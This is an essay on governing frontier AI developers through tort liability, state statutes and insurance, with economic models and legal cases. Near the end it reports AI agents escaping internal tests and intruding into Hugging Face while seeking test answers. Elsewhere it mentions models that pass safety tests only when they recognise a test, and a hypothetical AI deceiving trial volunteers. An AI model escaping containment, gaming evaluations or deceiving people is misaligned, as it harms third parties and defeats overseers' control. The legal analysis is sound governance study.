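# Tort liability and state legislation as means of governing frontier AI developers

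## Tort law, frontier developers and the powers of the states

American states govern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly through tort liability and legislation. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. State legislation on frontier AI places duties on developers before anyone has been harmed and penalizes those who neglect them. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the existing rules that apply before harm occurs "anemic". Ramakrishnan expects the common law of torts, which judges make by deciding cases, to be the main form of governance until those rules become stronger.

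In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age 16. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that the chatbot continued harmful conversations with Adam for months and kept him from reaching out to family and friends. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in a San Francisco court that October, gives a fair picture of what a court can order. The parents ask for money for their own loss, including funeral costs and the loss of their son's companionship, and on Adam's behalf for what he suffered before he died. They also want a refund of his subscription and an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to check users' ages, give parents controls, end conversations automatically when methods of self-harm come up, and submit to an independent audit every quarter. At one point they also ask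 for the deletion of models that OpenAI built from minors' conversations without proper safeguards.

A judgment would affect OpenAI's companies first, but the Raines are also suing the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. They want all the defendants to be held "jointly and severally" liable, which would let the family collect the whole sum from any one of them. An injunction would affect more people, since every ChatGPT user would have to go through the age check.

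Courts can issue some orders quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until early May and to give his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before she sued, so that part of the order only prevented the company from restoring it.

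### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most tort claims over accidental harm rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the person suing) must prove all four elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant had a legal obligation to be careful toward the injured person. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage. The duty does not come from a contract, so a developer can owe it to a stranger who has never opened an account. Defendants still contest duty, and a developer that wins on it usually avoids any trial over how careful it was. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's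 Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

Breach means taking less care than a reasonable company would have taken. To decide this, judges and juries look to earlier decisions, expert opinion and industry custom. The Raines allege that a reasonable company would have kept an earlier rule under which ChatGPT refused to discuss suicide. A developer that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, however bad the outcome.

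Causation has two parts. The breach must have contributed to the harm in fact; in the Raines' words, it must have been "a substantial factor" in Adam's death. The harm must also be of a kind that the defendant could have foreseen. Foreseeability matters a great deal when someone else uses a model to help commit a crime, because courts now tend to excuse a defendant who could not have foreseen the misuse. Causation can also be hard to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved.

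Damage means an actual injury. Bodily harm and property damage clearly count, while tort law protects feelings and reputation more narrowly. Harm to society at large, such as election interference, seldom counts. A near miss does not count either, so if a developer released a dangerous model with no safeguards and by luck nobody got hurt, nobody would have a negligence claim.

### Other terms of a lawsuit

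Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care, so the plaintiff need not prove breach. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and they are reluctant to add to the list. Product liability is the set of rules that holds makers and sellers responsible for defective products. People often call it strict, but it mixes strict and fault-based rules, and the mixture varies from state to state. Plaintiffs need not choose between theories at the outset. The Raines plead both negligence and strict product liability, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law school, describes several other families suing under the same familiar doctrines over a new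 kind of harm.

Compensatory damages are money meant to make up for the victim's loss. Punitive damages are additional money meant to punish the defendant and deter others, and they require much worse conduct than ordinary carelessness. The Raines seek punitive damages in California by alleging that OpenAI acted with "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users.

Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, comes long before any verdict. A developer's documents may include test results, safety staff's warnings and messages about launch dates. Discovery is expensive enough that courts try not to repeat it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a San Francisco judge put 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding, partly to deal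 with shared discovery. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims end in settlement, an agreement in which the defendant typically pays and the plaintiff drops the case. They add that a final judgment can take years or even decades. So a developer can bear heavy costs from a suit that never produces a ruling, and the law on AI develops slowly, through the few cases that are not settled.

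### Who counts as a frontier developer

The term "frontier developers" usually refers to a handful of companies, which Ramakrishnan lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Tort law's duty of reasonable care binds a two-person startup as much as Google, but legislators who want to put special duties on the largest companies need to define the term. The states that have done so rely on two numbers.

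The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The count of operations includes those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes the developer makes to an existing model. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

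The other threshold is revenue, and a frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a laboratory inside a big corporation can still qualify as large even if it earns little itself. Most of the demanding duties fall only on large frontier developers, including the duty to publish a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

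California's legislators had already adopted the same thresholds in their 2025 law, SB 53, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York's legislators later aligned some of their key definitions with California's, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The $500 million threshold was a political choice. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also removed a provision that would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, and instead told a state technology department to recommend changes each year. Some such review seems necessary because the definition relies on the computing power used to build a model,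 and a company that learned to build an equally dangerous one with less would not be covered.

### Who makes the rules

Each of the 50 US states has its own body of tort law, which its judges develop case by case, and federal judges who hear tort suits ordinarily apply state law. The states' courts may well disagree over AI, as they have over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. A developer that offers one model nationwide has to take every state's law into account.

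State legislatures can override judge-made tort law by creating duties, changing what a plaintiff must prove, or removing liability. In 2026, Illinois legislators had very different proposals before them. Besides the act that became law, they received the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill under which a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms from its model unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. This is a safe harbor, which gives protection from some liability in return for meeting stated conditions. State legislatures can also stop their cities from regulating, and the Illinois act that became law reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

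Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, whether a judge or a legislature made it. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress has used its power over liability before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a special scheme of liability and compulsory insurance for civilian nuclear power, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protected online platforms from liability for content they host.

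State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to a count cited in *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to hiring software, and only a few of the enacted laws concern frontier developers. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he complained that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had so far been unwilling.

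### Lawsuits, attorneys general and permission in advance

In a private lawsuit, the person who was hurt sues, has to prove an injury and keeps any compensation. A state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can also sue in the public's name, often under a consumer-protection statute, and usually seeks civil penalties and a court order.

Private plaintiffs and states can sue the same company at the same time. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, chiefly accusing it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida's attorney general had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed five more suits in the same week as the eight states. The two kinds of case overlap somewhat, because states can also sue under common law. Florida's attorney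 general describes that state's suit as one for "statutory, common law, and equitable relief".

Licensing is a different sort of power because it requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it acts, as a drug maker must before selling a new medicine. Some provisions of the new state laws resemble licensing but require only registration. Starting in 2027, the Illinois General Assembly requires any large frontier developer that wants to build, release or run a frontier model in the state to keep an up-to-date disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the developer does not have to persuade an official that the model is safe. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a similar filing in New York.

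### How liability and state statutes interact

Developers therefore face pressure from tort liability after harm has happened, and from state statutes, or bills that may become statutes, before it does. The two cover different harms. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The death of one teenager is far below that threshold, so tort law matters much more than the frontier statute for a family like the Raines.

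The frontier statutes do not themselves give victims a way to sue. Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 does not impose downstream liability on developers. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the same firm's *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's bill creates no private right of action, so individuals cannot sue over a violation of it. But it preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

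Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a defendant has violated a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that followed, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive proof of negligence. Unless the legislature has said otherwise, complying with the statute is only some evidence of reasonable care, and a jury can still find that the company should have done more.

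Statutes can also correct a weakness of tort liability. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, since plaintiffs may later use a written warning as evidence. A developer that is legally required to assess those risks and publish a summary is less free to avoid learning about them.

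## How the prospect of paying damages is meant to change precautions

The prospect of a lawsuit can discourage a developer from looking for risks, but it also gives the developer a financial incentive to reduce them. Economists have modelled this incentive since the early 1970s. Their model shows when liability should lead a company to take a precaution and when it will fail to. Most proposals for AI liability try to fix one of these failures.

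### The Hand formula and the two liability rules

In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company had been careless in leaving a barge unattended before it broke loose in New York harbor. Hand compared the burden of the missing precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), and reasoned that the company was negligent if B was smaller. Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so economists usually apply the formula to the reduction in risk. If a precaution lowers the yearly probability of harm from P0 to P1, reasonable care includes it whenever

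B < (P0 − P1) × L.

Suppose a developer could cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.2% by spending $40 million a year on protecting a model from theft. This would reduce the expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) by 0.8% of $10 billion, or $80 million a year. That is twice what the precaution costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

A developer that can pay the full $10 billion will take this precaution under either negligence or strict liability. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell explains the reasoning in his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $100 million a year without the precaution and $60 million with it ($40 million for the precaution and $20 million for the remaining risk). Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing for the remaining risk,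 so it compares $100 million with $40 million.

A court needs less information under strict liability than under negligence, because it only has to measure the harm. Negligence also requires it to work out how much care the developer should have taken and how much it took. If the court cannot observe some part of the developer's conduct, it cannot set a standard for that part, and negligence gives the developer no legal reason to take enough care there. This could matter a lot for AI, since much of the relevant care consists of choices made inside the company, such as how hard a team tried to make a model misbehave before concluding that it was safe.

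The two rules also differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. Say that running the model earns the developer $50 million a year after its ordinary costs. The precaution costs $40 million and the remaining risk costs society another $20 million, so it would be better not to run the model. Under strict liability the developer would bear both costs, so it stops. Under negligence it pays only for the precaution, leaves the remaining risk to other people and makes a profit of $10 million. Shavell points out that courts define negligence almost entirely by the care a defendant took, partly because they would struggle to determine the right amount of driving or of any other activity. For a frontier developer, the amount of activity would include how many models it trains and how widely it releases them.

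Victims can sometimes prevent accidents too, and a person who expects full compensation has less reason to try. Courts therefore commonly reduce or refuse damages for careless victims. But Shavell showed that no rule based only on how much care each side takes can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity is more important to control. This favors strict liability when a model helps someone attack strangers, who could have done nothing to prevent it. The case for strict liability is weaker when a business loses money after letting a model run its payroll, because the business chose how much to rely on the model.

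### When the developer cannot pay

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer can pay whatever a court awards. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) deals with defendants who cannot pay in full. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. Companies are in the same position, and Shavell's main example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

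Let A be the most that the AI developer can pay. Its expected yearly costs then depend on A as follows.

| Amount the developer can pay (A) | Without the precaution, either rule | With the precaution, strict liability | With the precaution, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| $4.5 billion | $45 million | $49 million | $40 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $42 million | $40 million |

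Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the developer's chance of losing A, the most it can pay, from 1% to 0.2%. This saves an expected 0.8% of A, which exceeds the precaution's $40 million cost only if A is more than $5 billion. Under negligence, the precaution removes all of the developer's liability, including liability for the remaining 0.2% risk, so it saves an expected 1% of A, which exceeds $40 million if A is more than $4 billion. A developer able to pay $4.5 billion would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability, and one able to pay $1 billion would not take it under either rule.

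Negligence has this advantage only if the developer expects the court to recognize the missing precaution. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a jury would excuse the omission, skipping the precaution has an expected cost of only 0.5% of A, and taking it is worthwhile only if the developer has more than $8 billion at stake. That 50% estimate may be roughly right for a new technology with few settled standards.

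Shavell also assumed that care takes effort but does not reduce the money available to pay victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply, drops that assumption and reaches the opposite ranking, with more care under strict liability than under negligence. Dropping it changes little in this example. If the $40 million comes out of the funds that would pay a judgment, the threshold under strict liability falls from $5 billion to $4.99 billion and the threshold under negligence stays at $4 billion. The change would matter more if a developer could adjust its safety spending in small steps, or if that spending took up a large part of its assets.

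A developer that cannot pay full damages will also take on too much risky activity. A developer with $1 billion in assets that takes no precautions imposes $100 million a year of expected harm on others but faces an expected penalty of only $10 million. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay, the company has no further financial reason to care if the harm gets larger.

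Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the harm. They can pay for wrongful deaths like Adam Raine's many times over. When a judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, Semafor reported that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors and Anthropic $32 billion. It is less clear that a developer could pay a $10 billion judgment, since it may have spent or promised most of that money for chips and data centers. None of them could pay for a catastrophe. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil gives the example of an accident that kills a million people. At $5 million a death, the damages would be $5 trillion, which no company could pay and no insurer would cover. Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable", and includes among them harms that would leave no working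 courts or nobody alive to sue.

Shavell considered several remedies and found a drawback in most of them. Courts or legislatures can extend liability to a richer party with some control over the defendant, such as a parent company. That would help with Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, but much less with an independent company. A law could require a minimum level of assets, but this would shut out companies that could easily afford the *expected* harm. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 that could, in a rare accident, do millions of dollars of damage. Criminal penalties give managers something other than money to lose, but at a high cost to society. The remaining options are to regulate safety directly or to require insurance.

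### When to use liability and when to regulate

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), Shavell named four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability mostly makes better use of companies' knowledge than regulation does, because it lets them choose their precautions, while a regulator has to decide in advance which ones to require. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, applies this reasoning to AI in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It argues that liability automatically grows with the risk and that developers are often best placed to find cheap ways of reducing that risk. Developers probably do know their own systems and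 staff best. Their advantage is less clear for catastrophic risks, because no developer has any experience of them and governments hold some of the relevant knowledge, for example about biological weapons. A developer also loses part of its advantage if it avoids studying its risks for fear of creating evidence.

Limits on what developers can pay in damages are a reason to favor regulation once the possible harm exceeds some tens of billions of dollars. They give little reason to regulate smaller harms, at least when the developer is among the richest.

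The chance of escaping suit favors regulation too. A developer can escape if nobody can trace a harm to its model or if the evidence is lost over a long delay. If victims would succeed in suing only half the time, the precaution in the example would save even a fully solvent developer under strict liability only the $40 million a year that it costs. Liability is even harder to apply to harm that a company causes through its effect on rivals. In a post for LawAI, Weil accepts that a lab near the frontier could push the leading labs to move faster and take less care, and that liability could not sensibly make that lab pay for the resulting harm.

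The administrative costs of liability and regulation are harder to compare. Under liability, court costs arise only if harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to inspect safe and unsafe companies alike. But there are only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, and a single suit over a novel technology can occupy expensive lawyers and experts for years, so a small supervisory office might well cost less than a few such suits.

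Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical tort, but that activities with large hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints in important respects. Frontier AI belongs in both groups, since one model can give bad advice to a teenager and help someone attack a water system. Regulation can also set a minimum while liability encourages a developer to do more where it knows of a cheap precaution. Ramakrishnan thinks a strong system for investigating and reducing risks before harm occurs is urgently needed. Weil wants liability to be the main means of governing AI, which requires a way to make a developer pay beforehand for a catastrophe that it could never pay for afterwards.

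### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes collecting damages for a possible catastrophe before it happens. Economists already justify punitive damages where injurers sometimes escape liability. If half of them do, doubling the damages for the rest restores the right incentive. Weil extends this idea from harms that people fail to sue over to harms that nobody could sue over. When an AI system causes a harm that the developer can pay for, and the same conduct also risked a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. This would "pull forward" the expected liability for the catastrophe.

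Weil's example in Noema is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate them. But the accident suggests that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have done far more harm.

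A simplified calculation shows how large such awards could be. If a kind of conduct carries a yearly probability q of a catastrophe with loss U, and produces n payable accidents a year on average, the punitive award in each accident has to be

q × U ÷ n

for the developer to bear the whole expected loss. Take a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Suppose also that the same conduct causes a payable accident once in 20 years, so that n is 0.05, and that the victims' own losses in such an accident are $2 million. The punitive award would then be $200 million, a hundred times the compensation.

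In a comment on the same post, Weil accepts that a developer might respond to punitive damages by eliminating the small accidents that give warning while doing little about the catastrophe. For example, a company could stop its system from deceiving trial volunteers without finding out why it deceived them. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the developer's cheapest ways of preventing the harm it can pay for would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The formula would give heavy weight to this elasticity, meaning how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer reduces the risk of smaller accidents. If a measure that halved such accidents would cut the catastrophic risk by only a quarter, a court could halve the award to $100 million.

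Even the smaller sum would face a constitutional limit. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages. The justices declined to set a fixed limit but wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. At nine to one, the clinical-trial victims could collect at most $18 million in punitive damages. Averaged over 20 years, that costs the developer $0.9 million a year, compared with an expected catastrophic loss of $10 million.

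The Supreme Court has allowed punitive damages to reflect potential harm, which favors Weil's proposal. In TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), it let stand a $10 million award on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court explained that it meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, who would include nearly everyone killed in a catastrophe. Ordinary punitive damages also require something like malice or conscious disregard, while Weil wants to reach developers who were merely careless or who took reasonable care. Weil concedes that existing law on punitive damages fits these risks badly. A legislature could drop the malice requirement by statute, but awards would still have to satisfy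 the Due Process Clause.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the same constitutional doubt and adds some practical ones. Courts may have trouble finding harms that are correlated with catastrophe and that a developer can pay for, and an occasional large award is an unreliable guide to what a developer should do differently. In the example, if the jury puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the award rises from $200 million to $20 billion, which may itself be more than the developer can pay. Informed people disagree about such probabilities by much more than a factor of a hundred, and a jury would have little to go on besides the competing experts.

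In the LawAI post, Weil also accepts that liability will struggle with any catastrophe that is unlikely to be preceded by warning signs. If no smaller accident happens first, nobody has a case in which to claim the punitive damages. The proposal would do most for risks that build up through visible accidents, and even for those it would need a considerable change in the law.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

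Requiring insurance is a more conventional way to make a company face losses beyond its assets. The requirement is needed because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If a developer with $1 billion in assets bought insurance against a $10 billion harm, nine-tenths of its premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell's model implies that such a company will buy no insurance unless it is strongly risk-averse and its assets exceed a certain level.

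The effect of an insurance mandate on precautions depends on whether the insurer can observe them. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. If the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution, it charges $20 million a year if the developer has and $100 million if it hasn't. The precaution lowers the premium by $80 million and costs $40 million, so even a developer with very little money takes it. If the insurer cannot check, it has to charge the same either way, so the developer saves $40 million by skipping the precaution and no longer has even its own assets at risk. Shavell's nuclear utility likewise neglects to train its operators because its insurer cannot judge the training. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) repeats the warning that insurance requirements can weaken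 incentives when insurers cannot observe care. The Soviet Union once banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared this effect.

An insurer could check some of a frontier developer's precautions, such as access controls on its models. It would find others harder to judge, such as safety tests, which may miss a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The case for insuring frontier AI therefore depends heavily on whether insurers can hire people able to evaluate such precautions.

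Congress faced a similar problem with civilian nuclear power. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, a reactor operator bought the private cover available, about $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act limited total liability to the sum of the two. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a shared pool. Each operator now buys a first layer of insurance, and if an accident at any plant costs more than that, all the operators must contribute. The combined fund is well over $10 billion. An operator therefore has some reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

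*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a comparable arrangement for "Critical AI Occurrences", a defined class of catastrophic events. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove fault. It would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers or customers. This saves on litigation and lets insurers concentrate their cover on one company. Liability would also be capped, so that insurers know the most they could lose.

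One objection to the cap is that a company that can pay $10 billion but owes at most $3 billion will behave like a company that has only $3 billion. In the running example, the precaution would then save the company $24 million a year and cost $40 million, so the company would not take it. The paper's reply is that bankruptcy already caps what any company pays. That reply is fair for a startup but much weaker for a company with hundreds of billions in revenue. To get the industry insured, a lawmaker who set the cap well below what the richest developers could pay would be weakening those developers' incentives to take precautions.

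The government could restore the incentive by charging developers for the risk above the cap. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* recommends that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. The paper prefers this to Weil's punitive damages because it would involve less litigation and make it clearer to developers which risks to reduce. Someone would still have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. A specialist agency could at least do so openly and revise its estimate every year, whereas under Weil's scheme a different jury would make the estimate in each case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a more modest case for private insurance. Insurers cannot cover human extinction, but measures that prevent an insurable catastrophe should also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two share causes.

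Weil also supports compulsory insurance. A summary of Weil's talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes required coverage that would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. If a developer had to hold $10 billion of coverage and no insurer would sell it, the developer could not lawfully release the model. The mandate would therefore work much like a license that private insurers could grant or refuse.

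### What insurers cover and exclude

That possibility is not remote, since many insurers were trying to stop covering AI risk in 2025 and 2026. Businesses usually buy general liability policies to cover injuries and property damage they cause. Older policies usually do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* refers to this situation in its title. A standard AI exclusion for these policies came into use in January 2026. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, one form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries arising from generative AI, and a parallel form does the same for claims over products and completed work. Insurers can choose whether to add these forms.

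Many insurers want to exclude AI damage from their policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to do so in general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. W.R. Berkley went further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, which removes cover for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI. It applies to policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in July that interest in exclusions was still rising. At the same time, a smaller group of insurers and startups was selling policies written specifically for AI.

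Most of these exclusions affect AI developers less directly than they affect ordinary businesses that use AI. Frontier developers negotiate their own cover and have not been able to get much. Semafor reported that OpenAI had obtained some cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, perhaps as much as $300 million, though sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million is 3% of the $10 billion harm in the example, and less than a third of the property damage that would count as catastrophic in Illinois. EconoFact, which publishes economists' briefings, says insurers are cautious partly because they lack reliable data on AI incidents from which to predict losses.

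Developers that cannot buy enough insurance have to rely on their own money. EconoFact reports that some have considered self-insurance, which means setting aside investors' funds to pay claims, and Anthropic paid part of its copyright settlement itself. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company also disclosed that it had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. If more businesses find AI excluded from their own insurance policies, they will presumably ask developers for more of these promises, and developers will bear a larger share of the ordinary losses.

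Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, treats the shortage of insurance as a problem for the economy and proposes four policies to build a robust market for AI insurance. The shortage is less clearly bad for safety. A developer that insures itself has its own assets at stake and knows its own precautions, so on Shavell's reasoning it may take more care than one whose insurer cannot tell good security from bad. However, no one outside the company charges it for the losses it could not pay.

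Lawmakers also have to consider who ultimately pays for this insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off, even if it made AI safer, because insuring them against injury would become dramatically more expensive. They would lose overall if the extra cost exceeded the value of the added safety. The warning applies most to everyday injuries, which health and disability insurance already partly cover, and much less to a catastrophe that no policy would pay for. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise treat the insurance that developers could realistically buy as one factor that should inform how much liability to impose on them.

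## Negligence claims against a frontier developer

A developer or its insurer has to pay only if someone has a claim that could succeed under existing law. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, because state courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. A series of accidents in 2026 shows how a negligence claim would work.

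### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and they had escaped from an internal test. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the test's answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

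California's attorney general alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. In a television interview, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, described 17,000 actions over four and a half days (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). According to the state, OpenAI has told investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and has publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents.

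Anthropic had similar accidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

### Whom the duty protects, and from which losses

Hugging Face could sue without a contract with OpenAI, but the kind of loss it suffered is an obstacle. The general duty of care covers bodily injury and property damage, and it is not obvious that Hugging Face suffered either. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. The company later found that the agents had also reached five customer datasets. Its losses are probably mostly the cost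 of staff time and outside experts, and perhaps some lost business.

Lawyers call this purely economic loss, and courts allow people to recover it in negligence only in narrow circumstances. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), for example, a huge gas leak had driven thousands of families out of part of Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court refused to let the businesses sue in negligence, partly because it saw no workable way to decide which of the many affected businesses should recover.

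OpenAI would surely cite that decision. Hugging Face could answer that it was the target of the intrusion, not a bystander, and that the agents damaged its property by interfering with its data. But courts disagree about whether data is property, and copying a file leaves the original intact. Individuals would find a negligence claim even harder to win. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations about intrusions, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Unless somebody misuses those records, the employees' main injury is worry, and negligence law seldom compensates worry alone.

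OpenAI's liability may therefore depend on luck. If the same agents had shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, the ordinary duty of care would plainly have applied, even though OpenAI's mistakes would have been no worse.

### What counts as reasonable care

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose researchers ask a new model to create a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable for careless development. The real accident did far less damage, but a plaintiff would likewise argue about how well the developer contained the test and how closely it watched the test.

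The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the fullest case for a breach, although the state is suing on grounds other than negligence. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with models, and that it used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI also allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

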